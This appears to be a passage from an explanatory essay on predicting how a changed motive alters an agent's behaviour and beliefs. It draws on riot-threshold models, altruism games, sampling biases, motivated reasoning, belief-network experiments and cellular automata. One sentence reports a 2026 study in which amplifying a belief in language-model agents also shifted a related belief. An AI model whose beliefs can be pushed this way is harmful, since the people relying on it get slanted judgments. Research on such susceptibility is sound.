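*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

where *r*(*t*) is the share rioting at step *t*, and *F*(*x*) is the share of people with thresholds of *x* or less. The riot stops growing when *F*(*r*) = *r*.

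The result is fragile because it depends on the crowd having no one to spare. If there were one extra person at every step, so that at least *L* + 2 people had thresholds of *L* or less for every *L* up to 98, no change to one member could keep anyone else out of the riot.

Granovetter found a similar jump in crowds with a more realistic mix of people, whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25. As the standard deviation of the thresholds increases, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about 6, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2.

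Nobody has a list of everyone's thresholds for a real crowd. Suppose thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city and 100 people gather at random. Granovetter calculated a 37% chance that the crowd contains nobody with threshold 0, and a 14% chance that it contains one such person but nobody with threshold 1. So about half of such crowds would have at most one rioter.

Friendships can also change whether a person joins a riot. Someone with a threshold of 50% would not ordinarily join when 48 of the 100 people in a crowd are rioting. But if 20 of those people are friends, 15 of them rioting, and the person gives friends twice as much weight as strangers, the weighted count is 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships of this kind, the riot of 100 most often shrank to a single rioter, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond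 five to ten.

### A little randomness in each person

Real people don't know to the exact number how many rioters they would need to see. Macy and Evtushenko therefore replaced the sharp threshold with a probability of rioting:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(*m*(*T* − *L*)))

where *T* is the person's threshold and *L* the share already rioting, both in percent. The formula has the same shape as the one for an agent that chooses between plans with a little randomness. A person whose threshold has just been reached riots with probability 0.5, and a larger *m* means less randomness. Macy and Evtushenko used *m* = 0.2 and the noisier *m* = 0.1, and they let rioters drop out again. At *m* = 0.2, people act against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, nearly always when the riot is close to the size they are waiting for.

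In the altered crowd with a single rioter, each of the two people with threshold 2 now has a 45% chance of joining. The person with threshold 3 has a 40% chance, and the person with threshold 10 has a 14% chance. Somebody is almost certain to join, so the missing threshold no longer stops the riot. One person's motives also matter less, because at *m* = 0.2, raising a person's threshold by one point lowers their chance of joining by at most 5 percentage points.

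Macy and Evtushenko found that a little unpredictability in each person made the crowd's behavior more predictable. They simulated 100 crowds of 100 people, with thresholds drawn from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. With sharp thresholds, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost in full and the rest did not, so the standard deviation of the final share of rioters was 42 percentage points. With *m* = 0.2, the crowds converged on a full riot, and the differences between them almost vanished within 25 steps. At *m* = 0.1, this took four steps.

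The probability formula is both smooth and random, so either feature could have removed the differences between crowds. To find out which did, they restored the sharp threshold but gave everyone a 3% chance of acting against it. The differences disappeared again, which suggests that the randomness was responsible.

The improvement depends on the size of the group and on what its members want. In crowds of 1,000, the differences disappeared within 10 steps. In groups of 10, the standard deviation was still 21 points after 100 steps, compared with 27 for sharp thresholds. For the evenly spread thresholds in Granovetter's first example, randomness helped only modestly. Where too few people were ready to start a riot, it made prediction harder, because riots that would reliably have failed sometimes began by accident. All these results come from simulated crowds. The engineer's office, where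 a handful of colleagues react to one person's need for approval, is closer in size to the group of 10.

### How caring more can leave everyone worse off

An agent that works alone and always picks the best plan never does less for others when it gives them more weight. This is no longer guaranteed when other agents can react to it. *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* (Bernheim and Stark, 1988) argues that altruists are often easy to exploit and may be extremely reluctant to punish betrayal, and that either trait can harm both them and the people they care about.

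A small game shows how exploitation can alter the outcome. Ann has savings, and her brother Ben cares only about himself. Ben decides whether to work, and then Ann decides whether to help him with money. She maximises her own payoff plus *w* times his.

| What happens | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ben works, Ann doesn't help | 10 | 6 |
| Ben works, Ann helps | 7 | 8 |
| Ben doesn't work, Ann doesn't help | 10 | 2 |
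| Ben doesn't work, Ann helps | 7 | 7 |

If Ben doesn't work, Ann's help lowers her payoff by 3 and raises his by 5. At *w* = 0.5 his gain is worth only 2.5 to her, so she would refuse. Ben foresees this and works, which leaves Ann with 10 and Ben with 6. At *w* = 0.7 his gain is worth 3.5 to her, so she would help. Ben stops working and gets 7, while Ann's payoff drops to 7.

So far Ben has gained from Ann's greater concern, but that can change if Ann looks ahead. Suppose she can lock her savings away before Ben decides. This leaves each of them 1 worse off, Ben because he can no longer borrow from her in an emergency. Ben then has to work, and they end up with 9 and 5. At *w* = 0.7, Ann values this outcome at 9 + 0.7 × 5 = 12.5, compared with 7 + 0.7 × 7 = 11.9 if she leaves the savings within reach. She therefore locks them away, and both are worse off than when she cared less about him.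 *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* describes this kind of case, in which an altruist does something undesirable to discourage later exploitation.

The order of moves matters here. If Ann could decide about help before Ben chose, and stick to her decision with no loss to herself, she would refuse, Ben would work, and they would get 10 and 6, the result she likes best. But *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2002) finds that an altruist who moves first can generally get the result she likes best only if a small change in a selfish person's action affects nobody else's payoff. Ben's work meets this condition, but it wouldn't if he and Ann ran a shop together.

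Modeling reluctance to punish requires a different game. Two business partners start with 10 each, and each has paid a deposit. Either can cheat, gaining 2 and costing the other 4. The victim can then claim the cheat's deposit, which costs the cheat 5 but gains the victim only 1 after legal fees.

A partner who gives the other partner's payoff a weight of *w* will claim the deposit only if 1 > 5*w*, which means *w* is below 0.2. Without the threat of a claim, a partner will cheat only if 2 > 4*w*, which means *w* is below 0.5.

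| Weight *w* of both partners | Claims the deposit if cheated | Cheats | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Yes | No | 10 |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | No | Yes | 8 |
| Above 0.5 | No | No | 10 |

Now suppose only one partner changes, from *w* = 0 to *w* = 0.3. This partner, the altruist, still doesn't cheat, because the selfish partner would claim the deposit. But the altruist would no longer claim the deposit if cheated, so the selfish partner can cheat safely and ends up with 12 while the altruist has 6. The altruist's conduct towards the partner is the same as before, and the outcome changes because the selfish partner responds to what the altruist would do if cheated.

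Povey (2020), in *Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment*, separates three effects of greater altruism, all of which appear in this game. Cheating becomes less tempting, punishing becomes less attractive, and punishment hurts less because a cheat who cares about the victim takes some comfort in the victim's payoff of 1.

Povey quotes a 1989 passage by Stark suggesting that some altruism can be worse than none, while high levels are almost always beneficial. The partners fit that pattern, but Povey's own model doesn't. In that model, people on an island finish their drinks one by one, and each either walks to the bin or throws the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A bottle reduces the neighbour's welfare by 1, and the walk reduces the walker's by between 0 and 1, depending on the distance. The islanders can threaten to throw their own bottles into the garden of anyone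 who litters. Povey proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that high enough altruism makes a litter-free island impossible.

The cases differ because the partners always gain 2 from cheating, while the temptation on the island varies. A weight above 0.5 therefore removes the problem for the partners. On the island, someone who gives neighbours a weight of 0.9 will still want to throw the bottle when avoiding the walk is worth 0.95 to them, and neighbours with the same concern for others are reluctant to retaliate.

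Some evidence suggests that real altruists punish less. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, cite an experiment in which American students could pay to punish people for contributing too little to a shared project. Students whose altruism was one standard deviation higher spent 0.13 standard deviations less on punishment. The effect is small, and the experiment compared different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person's altruism changed.

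Hwang and Bowles also work out how altruism affects effort in such a project. Each member chooses an effort *e* between 0 and 1, at a personal cost of *e*²/2, and every unit of effort brings a benefit *b* to each member. Members give each other's payoffs a basic weight *a*, their altruism. They add to this weight for people who put in more than half the possible effort and subtract from it for people who put in less, with a strength *λ*. When the total weight on someone falls below zero, they begin to punish that person, which happens when the person's effort is below

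(*λ* − *a*) / (2*λ*)

With *b* = 0.4, *λ* = 0.75 and no altruism, everyone puts in an effort of 0.50, just enough to escape punishment. If everyone's altruism rises to 0.15, effort falls to 0.40, which is now enough to escape punishment. As altruism rises further, members contribute out of concern for one another and effort increases, but it doesn't return to 0.50 until altruism reaches 0.25.

Altruism can also limit what formal rules achieve. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (Savva, Lombardi and Jain, 2026) studies groups in which everyone else acts together to give each person the best possible result. This solves the prisoner's dilemma, in which two selfish players betray each other although both would gain from cooperating. But Savva and colleagues prove that an institution's designer can reliably achieve fewer social goals with such people than with selfish ones. If people may rank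 the options in any strict order, the only efficient rules that work always give one particular person their first choice. These results assume that everyone behaves differently, which is a much larger change than a new weight in one agent.

### A few altruists in a large population

In a large population, the effect of one more altruist depends on how many there are already and on how they are connected. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, ask when altruists can make a partly selfish population worse off than an entirely selfish one. In one of their examples, two people who cooperate get 21 each and two who defect get 20 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector 22. If a share *u* of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

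*W*(*u*) = 20 − 17*u* + 18*u*²

The average payoff is 20 when everyone defects and 21 when everyone cooperates, but only about 16 when 47% cooperate. Selfish people always defect. Altruists choose whichever action would raise the average. If at least 47% of the population are altruists, the population can get stuck with exactly 47% cooperating, because one more cooperator would neither raise nor lower the average. The average payoff is then 20% lower than in a population with no altruists.

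A population probably would not stay there. If a few more agents cooperated, cooperating would raise the average and the other altruists would join in. If a few fewer did, all the altruists would go back to defecting. Hill and colleagues measure the harm by the worst state in which nobody has a reason to change, even if a small disturbance would end it.

They prove that altruists can lower the average payoff in this way only if its graph bends upwards, as it does here, and only if there are enough of them. The graph bends downwards in their other example, where the payoffs are 3 for two cooperators, 2 for two defectors, 1 for a lone cooperator and 6 for a lone defector, so *W*(*u*) = 2 + 3*u* − 2*u*². The average then rises with every additional altruist until 75% of the population cooperate, when it reaches about 3.1.

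Sometimes making one player altruistic is enough to get both players to cooperate. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (Peysakhovich and Lerer, 2017) studies a game in which two players each choose between hunting a stag and gathering mushrooms. Hunting together gives each player a payoff of 2, and gathering always gives 1. Suppose hunting alone gives −2. A selfish player will hunt only if the chance that the other player hunts is at least 75%. A player who cares equally about both payoffs also wants to avoid leaving the other to hunt alone, so they will hunt if that chance is at least 37.5%.

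Players who learn from experience can therefore settle on hunting together even if they start out less confident that the other will hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer prove that the range of starting beliefs that lead to joint hunting grows when either player cares more about the other. If one of them cares enough, joint hunting is the only outcome of learning, unless a player is certain from the start what the other will do.

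They then simulated groups of five learning agents. In a star arrangement, where four outer agents each played only against a central one, making the central agent altruistic could greatly improve the group's results. When everyone played against everyone else, even several altruists sometimes made no difference. This also happened in a game where the group's success depended on its least hard-working member, because an altruist's extra effort achieves nothing as long as anyone else makes less effort.

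In Schelling's model of segregation, people move between neighbourhoods according to who lives there, and a city can become divided even though everyone would prefer a mixed one. *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model* (Jensen, Matreux and colleagues, 2018) uses a version in which people care only about crowding. Each person's happiness peaks at 1 in a half-full block and falls to 0 in an empty or full one. The city is 40% full. Selfish people move to any block that suits them better, and they end up in blocks about 71% full, with an average happiness of 0.586. Nobody moves to the empty blocks, because the first person there would be alone.

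Altruists move whenever it raises the city's total score. They leave crowded blocks, because each departure makes the remaining neighbours slightly happier, and gather in an emptier one. Once enough of them live there, selfish people find the block attractive and move in. When it fills past the halfway point, the altruists leave and gather in another nearly empty block, and the process repeats until the crowding is gone.

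This takes roughly enough altruists to half-fill one block. In a city with 36 blocks of 225 homes, that is about 112 of the 3,240 residents, or 3.5%. By Jensen and colleagues' formulas, altruists have no effect when they make up less than about 2% of residents, and the average score then climbs from 0.586 to 1 as their share rises from 2% to 3.5%. Turning one selfish resident into an altruist could therefore have no lasting effect in one city and a noticeable effect in another that differs only by having a few dozen more altruists. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying the model directly to real cities, where people anticipate each other's moves and disagree about what would be best for everyone.

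### When a forecaster can predict the direction

Economists call actions strategic complements if an increase by one agent makes the others want to do more, and strategic substitutes if it makes them want to do less. Rioting in Granovetter's crowd is a strategic complement. Contributing to a charity that needs a fixed sum is usually a substitute, because a large gift from one donor leaves less of the sum for the others to cover.

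When agents' actions are complements, the direction of a change is easy to predict because no agent reacts in the opposite direction. If an altered motive leads one agent to do more, the others do more in response, and the first then does more still. Raising one person's threshold for joining a riot can therefore shrink the riot or leave it the same size, but can't enlarge it. A forecaster can know this without knowing anyone else's threshold, although the number of people kept out of the riot could be anything from 0 to 100.

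Suppose that, before anyone reacts, the engineer's stronger need for approval leads her to report four fewer faults a month. She has one colleague, and each of them changes their own number of reports by *k* for every extra fault the other reports. The value of *k* is positive if each becomes more candid when the other does, and negative if each tries to make up for what the other leaves out.

| | Engineer | Colleague | Total |
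|---|---|---|---|
| No reaction, *k* = 0 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| Complements, *k* = 0.6 | −6.25 | −3.75 | −10 |
| Substitutes, *k* = −0.6 | −6.25 | +3.75 | −2.5 |

The total is −4/(1 − *k*), so complements amplify the original change and substitutes dampen it. Amplification also magnifies errors in estimating *k*. A forecaster who estimates *k* at 0.7 when it is 0.6 will predict a fall of 13.3 instead of 10. With substitutes, an equal error, −0.5 instead of −0.6, leads to a prediction of 2.7 instead of 2.5.

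Hwang and Bowles's project works the same way when altruism is high enough that nobody needs punishing. Raising everyone's altruism then increases each member's effort at a rate of *b*/(1 − 2*λb*). With *b* = 0.4 and *λ* = 0.75, the direct effect is 0.4, but the full effect is 1.0 because members who see others working harder value them more and work harder themselves.

Haltiwanger and Waldman, in *The Role of Altruism in Economic Interaction*, examine when altruists or egoists have a disproportionately large effect on a mixed population, with applications to pollution and blood donation. In the two-reviewer calculation, the answer depends on the sign of *k*. A newly altruistic agent has a disproportionately large effect on the total when others respond by doing more, and a reduced effect when they respond by doing less.

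When more than two agents act as substitutes for one another, even the direction of one agent's reaction can be uncertain, because it depends on the strengths of the links between them as well as their signs. Suppose the engineer reports four fewer faults and a second reviewer makes up for half of them by reporting two more. A third reviewer reports 0.5 fewer faults for each extra one the second reports, but 0.2 more for each one the engineer leaves out. The two effects are a fall of 1 and a rise of 0.8, so the third reviewer's reports fall by 0.2. If the response to the engineer were 0.3 instead of 0.2, they would rise by 0.2.

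In Schelling's city, a newcomer makes a block more attractive to others while the block is less than half full, and less attractive after that, so neither rule applies to the whole city.

Even with complements, the guarantee applies only to agents' actions, not to their payoffs. In Hill and colleagues' first example, cooperation is a complement because it lowers a player's payoff by 1 against a cooperator and by 19 against a defector. Cooperation is zero among selfish people, so adding altruists can't reduce it. But adding them can raise cooperation to 47%, where the average payoff is lowest.

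The guarantee also applies only when the altered motive pushes all of the agent's behavior in the same direction. Greater concern for a partner makes an agent less willing to cheat, which encourages honesty on both sides, but also less willing to claim the deposit, which encourages the partner to cheat. To predict which effect will be stronger, a forecaster needs to know that partners stop claiming deposits at a weight of 0.2 but don't stop cheating until 0.5.

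## How does a changed motive alter what the agent learns and believes?

The business partners who could cheat each other knew the outcome of every move. Most agents have to learn what their actions lead to, and what they learn depends partly on what they want. A change in motive can therefore alter behaviour twice, first through the new goal and later through the beliefs it leads the agent to form. Forecasting with the agent's beliefs held fixed will miss the second change.

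### What the agent tries

An agent learns about many options only by trying them, so a motive that makes it give up on them sooner also leaves it with less evidence about them. *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001) calls the resulting bias the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat who sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, even a cold one.

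Suppose an option pays +3 or −1 with equal chance, so it is worth +1 on average, and agents permanently drop it if their average payoff so far is negative. If they judge it after one trial, half of them will have received −1, so they will drop a good option and never learn that their low opinion of it is false. One gain of 3 outweighs two losses of 1, so agents curious enough to try the option three times before judging it make this mistake only if all three trials pay −1, which happens one time in eight.

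Some agents who pass this first judgement will drop the option later, after a run of losses. Let *q* be the chance that an agent who judges after every trial ever drops it. Half of these agents drop it after the first trial. The other half have a total of 3, which must fall by 4 to become negative, and each fall of 1 has the same chance *q*. So *q* = ½ + ½*q*⁴, which gives about 54%. For agents who wait three trials before first judging, the chance is about 25%.

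The agents' errors also stop cancelling out. After one trial of an option worth +1, half the agents value it at +3 and half at −1, so their average estimate is correct. Most of the agents at +3 then keep trying it and their estimates fall towards +1, while the agents at −1 stay there. In the long run the average estimate is about −0.05.

In *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, Denrell proves that this bias remains when learners merely choose a disappointing option less often. If agents with a bad first trial try once more, and those with a good first trial try 99 times more, the average opinion will be about 0.51, still well below 1. Denrell also shows that most Bayesian learners underestimate the option, even though they update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

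Suppose the three-trial agents feel losses twice as strongly, so that −1 counts as −2. The option is still worth having, at +0.5 on average, but one gain and two losses now add up to −1, so half the agents drop it instead of an eighth. The proportion jumps when the weight on losses passes 1.5, so a forecaster who tested an increase from 1 to 1.4 would have seen no effect on the first judgement.

Denrell and March show that learning alone produces a bias against risky and novel options, so avoidance that looks like a strong dislike of risk may come partly from a false belief. Denrell has used the same mechanism to explain discrimination and in-group bias. It could also affect the engineer who now needs more approval. If one blunt review gets a cold reply and she never writes another, she won't discover that most of her colleagues would have thanked her.

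Denrell and March find that slower or less precise learning, or a less reliable memory, weakens the bias. But these changes also make agents more likely to persist with options that really are bad. If payoffs of −3 and +1 were equally likely, agents who tried an option three times before judging it would lose 3 on average, compared with 1 for those who judged it after the first trial.

### What the agent wants to be true

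The hot stove effect can mislead an agent that weighs its evidence impartially. In *Mindful Economics*, Bénabou and Tirole (2016) examine agents that weigh evidence with bias because they value some beliefs for reasons other than accuracy. A hopeful belief is pleasant to hold, and confidence can help a person persevere with a long project or convince others.

In their model, an agent receives good or bad news, lives with the resulting belief and acts on it, and later learns the truth. When the news is bad, the agent chooses, usually unconsciously, between accepting it and forgetting or misreading it. Accepting it leads to better decisions, while forgetting or misreading it makes life easier until the resulting mistakes cause harm.

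Suppose a homeowner who can't sell hears that house prices may crash. Dismissing the warning adds 10*a* to the owner's well-being through comfort, where *a* is the weight the owner gives to feeling hopeful, and subtracts 4 through later mistakes. The owner will dismiss it if *a* is above 0.4. If the house is twice as valuable, so that the comfort adds 20*a* while the mistakes still subtract 4, the owner will dismiss the warning if *a* is above 0.2. Bénabou and Tirole call beliefs that vary in this way "stakes-dependent".

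In several experiments, people received the same evidence but had different reasons to like it. In one, pairs of people read the file of a lawsuit over a traffic accident, then bargained over a settlement, each representing one side. They also earned money for correctly predicting the judge's ruling. When they learned which side they were on before reading the file, their predictions diverged widely and bargaining often stalled. When they learned it afterwards, they disagreed far less. Having a side seems to have influenced how they took in the evidence more than how they argued from it later.

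In another experiment, people predicted a series of events and then received randomly assigned stakes in the outcomes. Those who stood to lose if their prediction came true showed a significant tendency to reverse it. A bias towards their first opinion would have made them keep it. These experiments changed what people stood to gain, but not how much they cared about gaining it. Both enter the homeowner's calculation in the same way, but showing that they have the same effect on real people would require a different kind of experiment.

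People also revise their beliefs more after good news than after bad. When researchers told college students the true average earnings of graduates, students who had guessed $1,000 too low raised the forecast of their own earnings by $347, while those who had guessed $1,000 too high lowered theirs by only $159. Memory can show a similar bias. Two months after an intelligence test, people were six times as likely to wrongly remember answering a question correctly as to wrongly remember answering it incorrectly. When shown questions they had never seen, 56% "remembered" answering them correctly and 9% "remembered" answering them incorrectly.

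People can also avoid getting the information at all. Many people at risk of Huntington's disease refuse a free and accurate test, even though they could take it anonymously.

A stronger desire for success can make an agent either more or less optimistic about its abilities. Bénabou and Tirole describe an athlete who needs a reason to train. If effort can make up for a lack of talent, the athlete may decide that past wins were lucky. The direction of the bias depends on which belief would be useful, so a forecaster needs to know the agent's situation as well as its new motive.

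Intelligence offers little protection against self-serving errors. Bénabou and Tirole cite studies in which people who scored highest on tests of reflective thinking and numeracy were less prone than others to such errors on neutral questions, but more prone to them on charged ones such as gun control.

In Bénabou and Tirole's model, one agent's denial spreads to others when it harms them. If colleagues' blind optimism makes a disaster worse, the truth becomes more painful and others have more reason to deny it. If their optimism leads them to work harder for a good cause, the bad news becomes easier for everyone else to face, which limits the denial. Denial is therefore contagious where it does the most damage, and it tends to spread down a hierarchy, starting with the people whose decisions matter most.

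### Whether one changed belief changes others

If an altered motive changes one belief, and beliefs depend on one another, a forecaster has to trace the effects on the others too. Brandt and Sleegers (2021), in *Evaluating Belief System Networks as a Theory of Political Belief System*, treat a person's political attitudes and identities as a causal network. They use an Ising model, originally devised for magnets, in which each element tends to align with its neighbours.

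In a simple model of linked attitudes, the chance of supporting a policy is 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)), where *s* is the number of linked attitudes that favour the policy minus the number that oppose it. If the policy has one link, to a favourable attitude, reversing that attitude cuts the chance of support from 73% to 27%. If it has four links, all to favourable attitudes, reversing one attitude cuts the chance only from 98% to 88%. Links can therefore spread a change from one attitude to another, but several links that agree also make an attitude harder to change.

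Brandt and Sleegers show by simulation that such a network can reproduce at least six known patterns in political opinion. The simulation doesn't establish that real attitudes cause one another. Establishing that requires an experiment that changes one attitude and measures the rest.

Coppock and Green (2022) ran several experiments in *Do Belief Systems Exhibit Dynamic Constraint?* In the largest, people read either no article or one of four newspaper articles criticising government waste or interference in markets. The articles covered transport spending, a flat tax, veterans' health care and the regulation of Wall Street. Everyone then answered four questions on each topic. If beliefs about government form a system, an article on one topic should affect opinions on the other three. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations.

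| Sample | People | Effect on the article's topic | Effect on the other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 3,001 | 0.42 | 0.004 |
| Political and business elite | 2,181 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Online survey panel | 2,524 | 0.245 | −0.02 |

Nine of 144 possible effects on other topics were statistically significant, about as many as chance would produce, and none remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. *Errata on Coppock and Green (2022)* corrects the pooled spillover from the published 1.4% of the direct effect to −1.7%. The range of uncertainty, from −8% to 6%, is unchanged.

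In a second experiment, Coppock and Green chose more closely related topics. Mentioning employers' religious convictions raised agreement, by 0.44 points on a seven-point scale, that employers could refuse to hire gay people. It had no clear effect on answers to four related questions about same-sex marriage and school prayer, although answers to all five questions were correlated.

These failures to change a second attitude are more informative than a success would be. If a message about one topic changes two attitudes, the change in the first may have caused the change in the second, or the message may have affected both directly. If the message changes only the attitude it targets, Coppock and Green can rule out that the change spread to the other.

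Turner-Zwinkels and Brandt (2022), in *Belief system networks can be used to predict where to expect*, found that a change in one attitude did spread to others. In two experiments, each with about 3,000 Americans, they first used people's answers to map how the sample's attitudes were connected, and recorded predictions of which would move and how far. They then tried to change opinions about terrorism or banking in one experiment, and crime or banking in the other. Other attitudes typically moved more if they were closer to the target on the map. Brandt told Grossmann (2022), in an interview for *How we connect our political beliefs*, that these secondary changes were "not big", because persuasion has small effects to begin with.

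In *Tailored interventions into broad attitude networks towards the COVID-19 pandemic*, Chambon, Dalege and colleagues (2022) mapped the links between the attitudes of 6,093 Dutch people, then showed some of them news articles meant to change one attitude. Articles about trust in the authorities, which had many links, also changed support for the pandemic rules and beliefs about whether others were obeying them. Articles about whether others obeyed, which had few links, changed nothing else significantly.

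Articles about economic harm changed people's worries and negative feelings but did not significantly change their rating of the harm itself, which the articles were meant to change. The study excluded anyone who did not correctly answer a question about the article, and in one group only 55.5% answered correctly. The remaining participants may therefore have differed between groups in ways that random assignment would otherwise have prevented.

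Keskintürk (2025), in *Dynamic Constraint and Other Beautiful Lies*, says that researchers often hope to find this kind of spread but rarely do. *Evaluating Dynamic Constraint in Belief Systems* reports an experiment in which Keskintürk gave 2,414 Americans facts about income inequality and social mobility, and told some of them that the two issues were connected. Each set of facts had a large effect on the belief it addressed and none on more peripheral beliefs, whether or not participants were told about the connection. Keskintürk also says that researchers tend to leave such results unpublished. If so, published studies exaggerate how often beliefs change together.

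*AI Agents are Vulnerable to Radicalization* (2026) reports that amplifying an important belief in language-model agents also moved a related belief, while an unimportant one stayed comparatively stable. By Coppock and Green's reasoning, the conversation may have moved both beliefs directly.

Correlations between attitudes are therefore a poor guide to how changing one attitude will affect the others. Coppock and Green's elite sample held much more consistent opinions across topics than their other samples did, yet a change in one opinion spread no further to others. Brandt argues that survey correlations mostly reflect divisions in society, not connections between ideas in one person's mind. Coppock and Green suggest that other people may enforce consistency, since their respondents moved towards more consistent positions when someone pointed out a contradiction. If so, a belief altered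 by a new motive may affect a person's other beliefs mainly through the influence of people around them.

Even a network model that captures something real about beliefs may not predict which way they will change. *Using a cognitive network model of moral and social beliefs to explain belief change* presents a model that predicted how much people's beliefs about genetically modified food and vaccines changed, but not whether people became more or less convinced that these products were safe.

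### What the agent can foresee about itself

An agent may not be the best judge of what a new motive would do to it. The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that a person facing a deep enough change can't know what it will be like. Paul's examples include becoming a parent and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire. People learn something from such experiences that they could have learned in no other way, and what they care about changes too.

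Paul's argument starts from a common picture of rational choice, in which people imagine each possible future, judge how good it would be for them, and choose the best. For some choices, that judgement depends on what the future would feel like. If a person can learn this only by living through the change, they cannot judge beforehand how good that future would be. A second problem is whether the person's values before or after the change should count. Someone who now dreads becoming a vampire might be delighted afterwards, but the change itself would have partly caused that delight.

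The philosopher Richard Pettigrew replies that people can assign probabilities to values they are unsure of, just as they can with anything else. Suppose someone rates their present life at 5. Of 100 similar people who made the change, 70 rate their lives at 8 and 30 at 2. The expected value of changing is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2, which is higher than 5 and so favours the change. The person can calculate this without knowing what an 8 feels like, because they can use testimony and data instead of imagination, including data from experiments that set out to change people's values.

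Paul objects that people who decide a matter this personal from statistics no longer choose by their own judgment, and suggests they choose instead by whether they want to discover who they would become. This is an objection to how the choice is made and doesn't affect the accuracy of the 6.2 forecast. It is also hard to say who counts as similar. If 70 of the 100 were already sociable, and nearly all the satisfied answers came from them, the average would be a poor forecast for a shy person.

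In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2019) proposes giving weight to a person's past, present and future values together, so the choice depends on how much weight each gets. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman warns against reasoning that a choice must be right because one will later be glad of it. People can become attached to almost any life they end up with, even one worse than the alternative.

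Testimony may also be too favourable because, if Bénabou and Tirole are right, people who have made an irreversible change have a large stake in believing that it went well. Comparing ratings from before and after the change would help only partly, because the change may alter the standard people use. Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy (2018) argue in *Transformative Treatments* that even randomised experiments can face this problem, since a deep enough change makes the treated people different in kind from the untreated.

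Paul argues that there are limits on what an agent can know about how its future will feel, but those limits don't prevent others from predicting its behaviour. A colleague could correctly predict that the engineer will soften her reviews without knowing how her new need for approval feels. The engineer could make the same prediction by watching people who already have that need.

### Which effects fade and which lock in

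A false belief tends to fade if the agent keeps meeting evidence against it, and to last if the belief leads the agent to avoid that evidence. An agent that overrates an option keeps using it and soon learns that it is worse than expected. An agent that underrates an option will correct its belief slowly if it still uses the option sometimes, but not if it has stopped using it for good.

Undoing the change in motive may not undo its effects on belief. Half of the agents who came to feel losses twice as strongly dropped a good option. Three-quarters of those who dropped it had one gain and two losses, which add up to +1 if losses go back to counting once. These agents will then return to the option if they remember the payoffs, but not if they remember only that they disliked it. The rest had three losses and will stay away in either case.

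Wishful beliefs should weaken when the agent no longer has a stake in them, or when the facts become undeniable. Repeated feedback may not be enough, since Bénabou and Tirole cite a proof that an agent can fail to learn bad news indefinitely, even if a new signal arrives in every period. They also describe how a belief can increase the stake that supports it. Someone who has put money or years into a project has a reason to believe in it, and that belief leads them to invest more, which strengthens the reason to believe. Reducing the original desire doesn't recover what the person has invested since.

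Changes produced by a single message partly fade. A month after reading the articles, Coppock and Green's respondents still differed from the control group on the article's topic, though by less than at first. Their opinions on other topics had still not moved, so the lack of spread wasn't just a delay. *Mapping Individual Level Belief Systems* (Cassario and Brandt, 2024) found that attitudes with more links to others were more stable over time, but had mixed results on whether people with densely linked attitudes were more stable overall. It also cites an experiment in which well-connected attitudes were no harder to change in the short term, though the experiment left out political identities, which are often the most connected.

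Denial can last longer in a group than in any of its members alone. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, two similar organisations can end up with one facing bad news and the other ignoring it, because each member's best response depends on what the others do. If one member of the second organisation stopped wanting reassurance, that person might start to face the bad news, but the others would have as much reason as before to ignore it.

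## Must a complex agent be simulated to be predicted?

The forecasts so far have used models small enough to solve on paper. A real agent plans, learns and provokes reactions at the same time, and each of these can depend on the others at every step. Running a changed agent may be the only way to find out what it will do. The strongest argument for that view comes from systems far simpler than any agent. Their rules fit in a small table and involve no chance, yet for some of them nobody has found a way to predict a later state without computing the steps before it.

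### One changed entry in a table

A cellular automaton is a set of cells that all change together, step by step, according to a fixed rule. In the simplest kind, the cells form a single row, each is black (1) or white (0), and a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule gives the next colour for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, numbered 0 to 255.

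Under rule 158, the middle cell of 111, 100, 011, 010 or 001 is black at the next step, and the middle cell of 110, 101 or 000 is white. Rule 30 differs in a single entry, because the middle cell of 111 becomes white. Starting from one black cell, the two rules give these rows:

| Step | Rule 158 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 111 | 111 |
| 2 | 11101 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1110011 | 1101111 |
| 4 | 111011101 | 110010001 |
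| 5 | 11100110011 | 11011110111 |

Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, point out that every even row of rule 158 consists of 1110 repeated, with a final 1. Anyone can therefore write down row 1,000 directly, as 1110 five hundred times and then a 1, while a simulation would need about a million cell updates to reach it.

Nobody has found a comparable formula for rule 30. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram (2019) offered money for proofs about the rule's centre column, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. By then, computers had run the rule for a billion steps without the column starting to repeat, but nobody had proved that it never would.

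A forecaster's formula for rule 158 would stop working if someone changed that one entry. An intervention can therefore change behaviour and also invalidate the shortcut that predicted it.

Stephen Wolfram conjectured that most complex-looking systems, like rule 30, can't be predicted without simulating every step, a property called computational irreducibility. This differs from chaos, in which tiny errors in measuring the starting point grow until they ruin the forecast. Rule 30 has no such errors because its starting point, a single black cell, is known exactly.

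### What irreducibility would mean

Zwirn and Delahaye show why the usual formulation, that row *n* can be computed only by first computing every earlier row, is too strict. A program could compute a slightly altered version of every row and correct only the last one. This program would not be a shortcut, even though it would never produce the true earlier rows.

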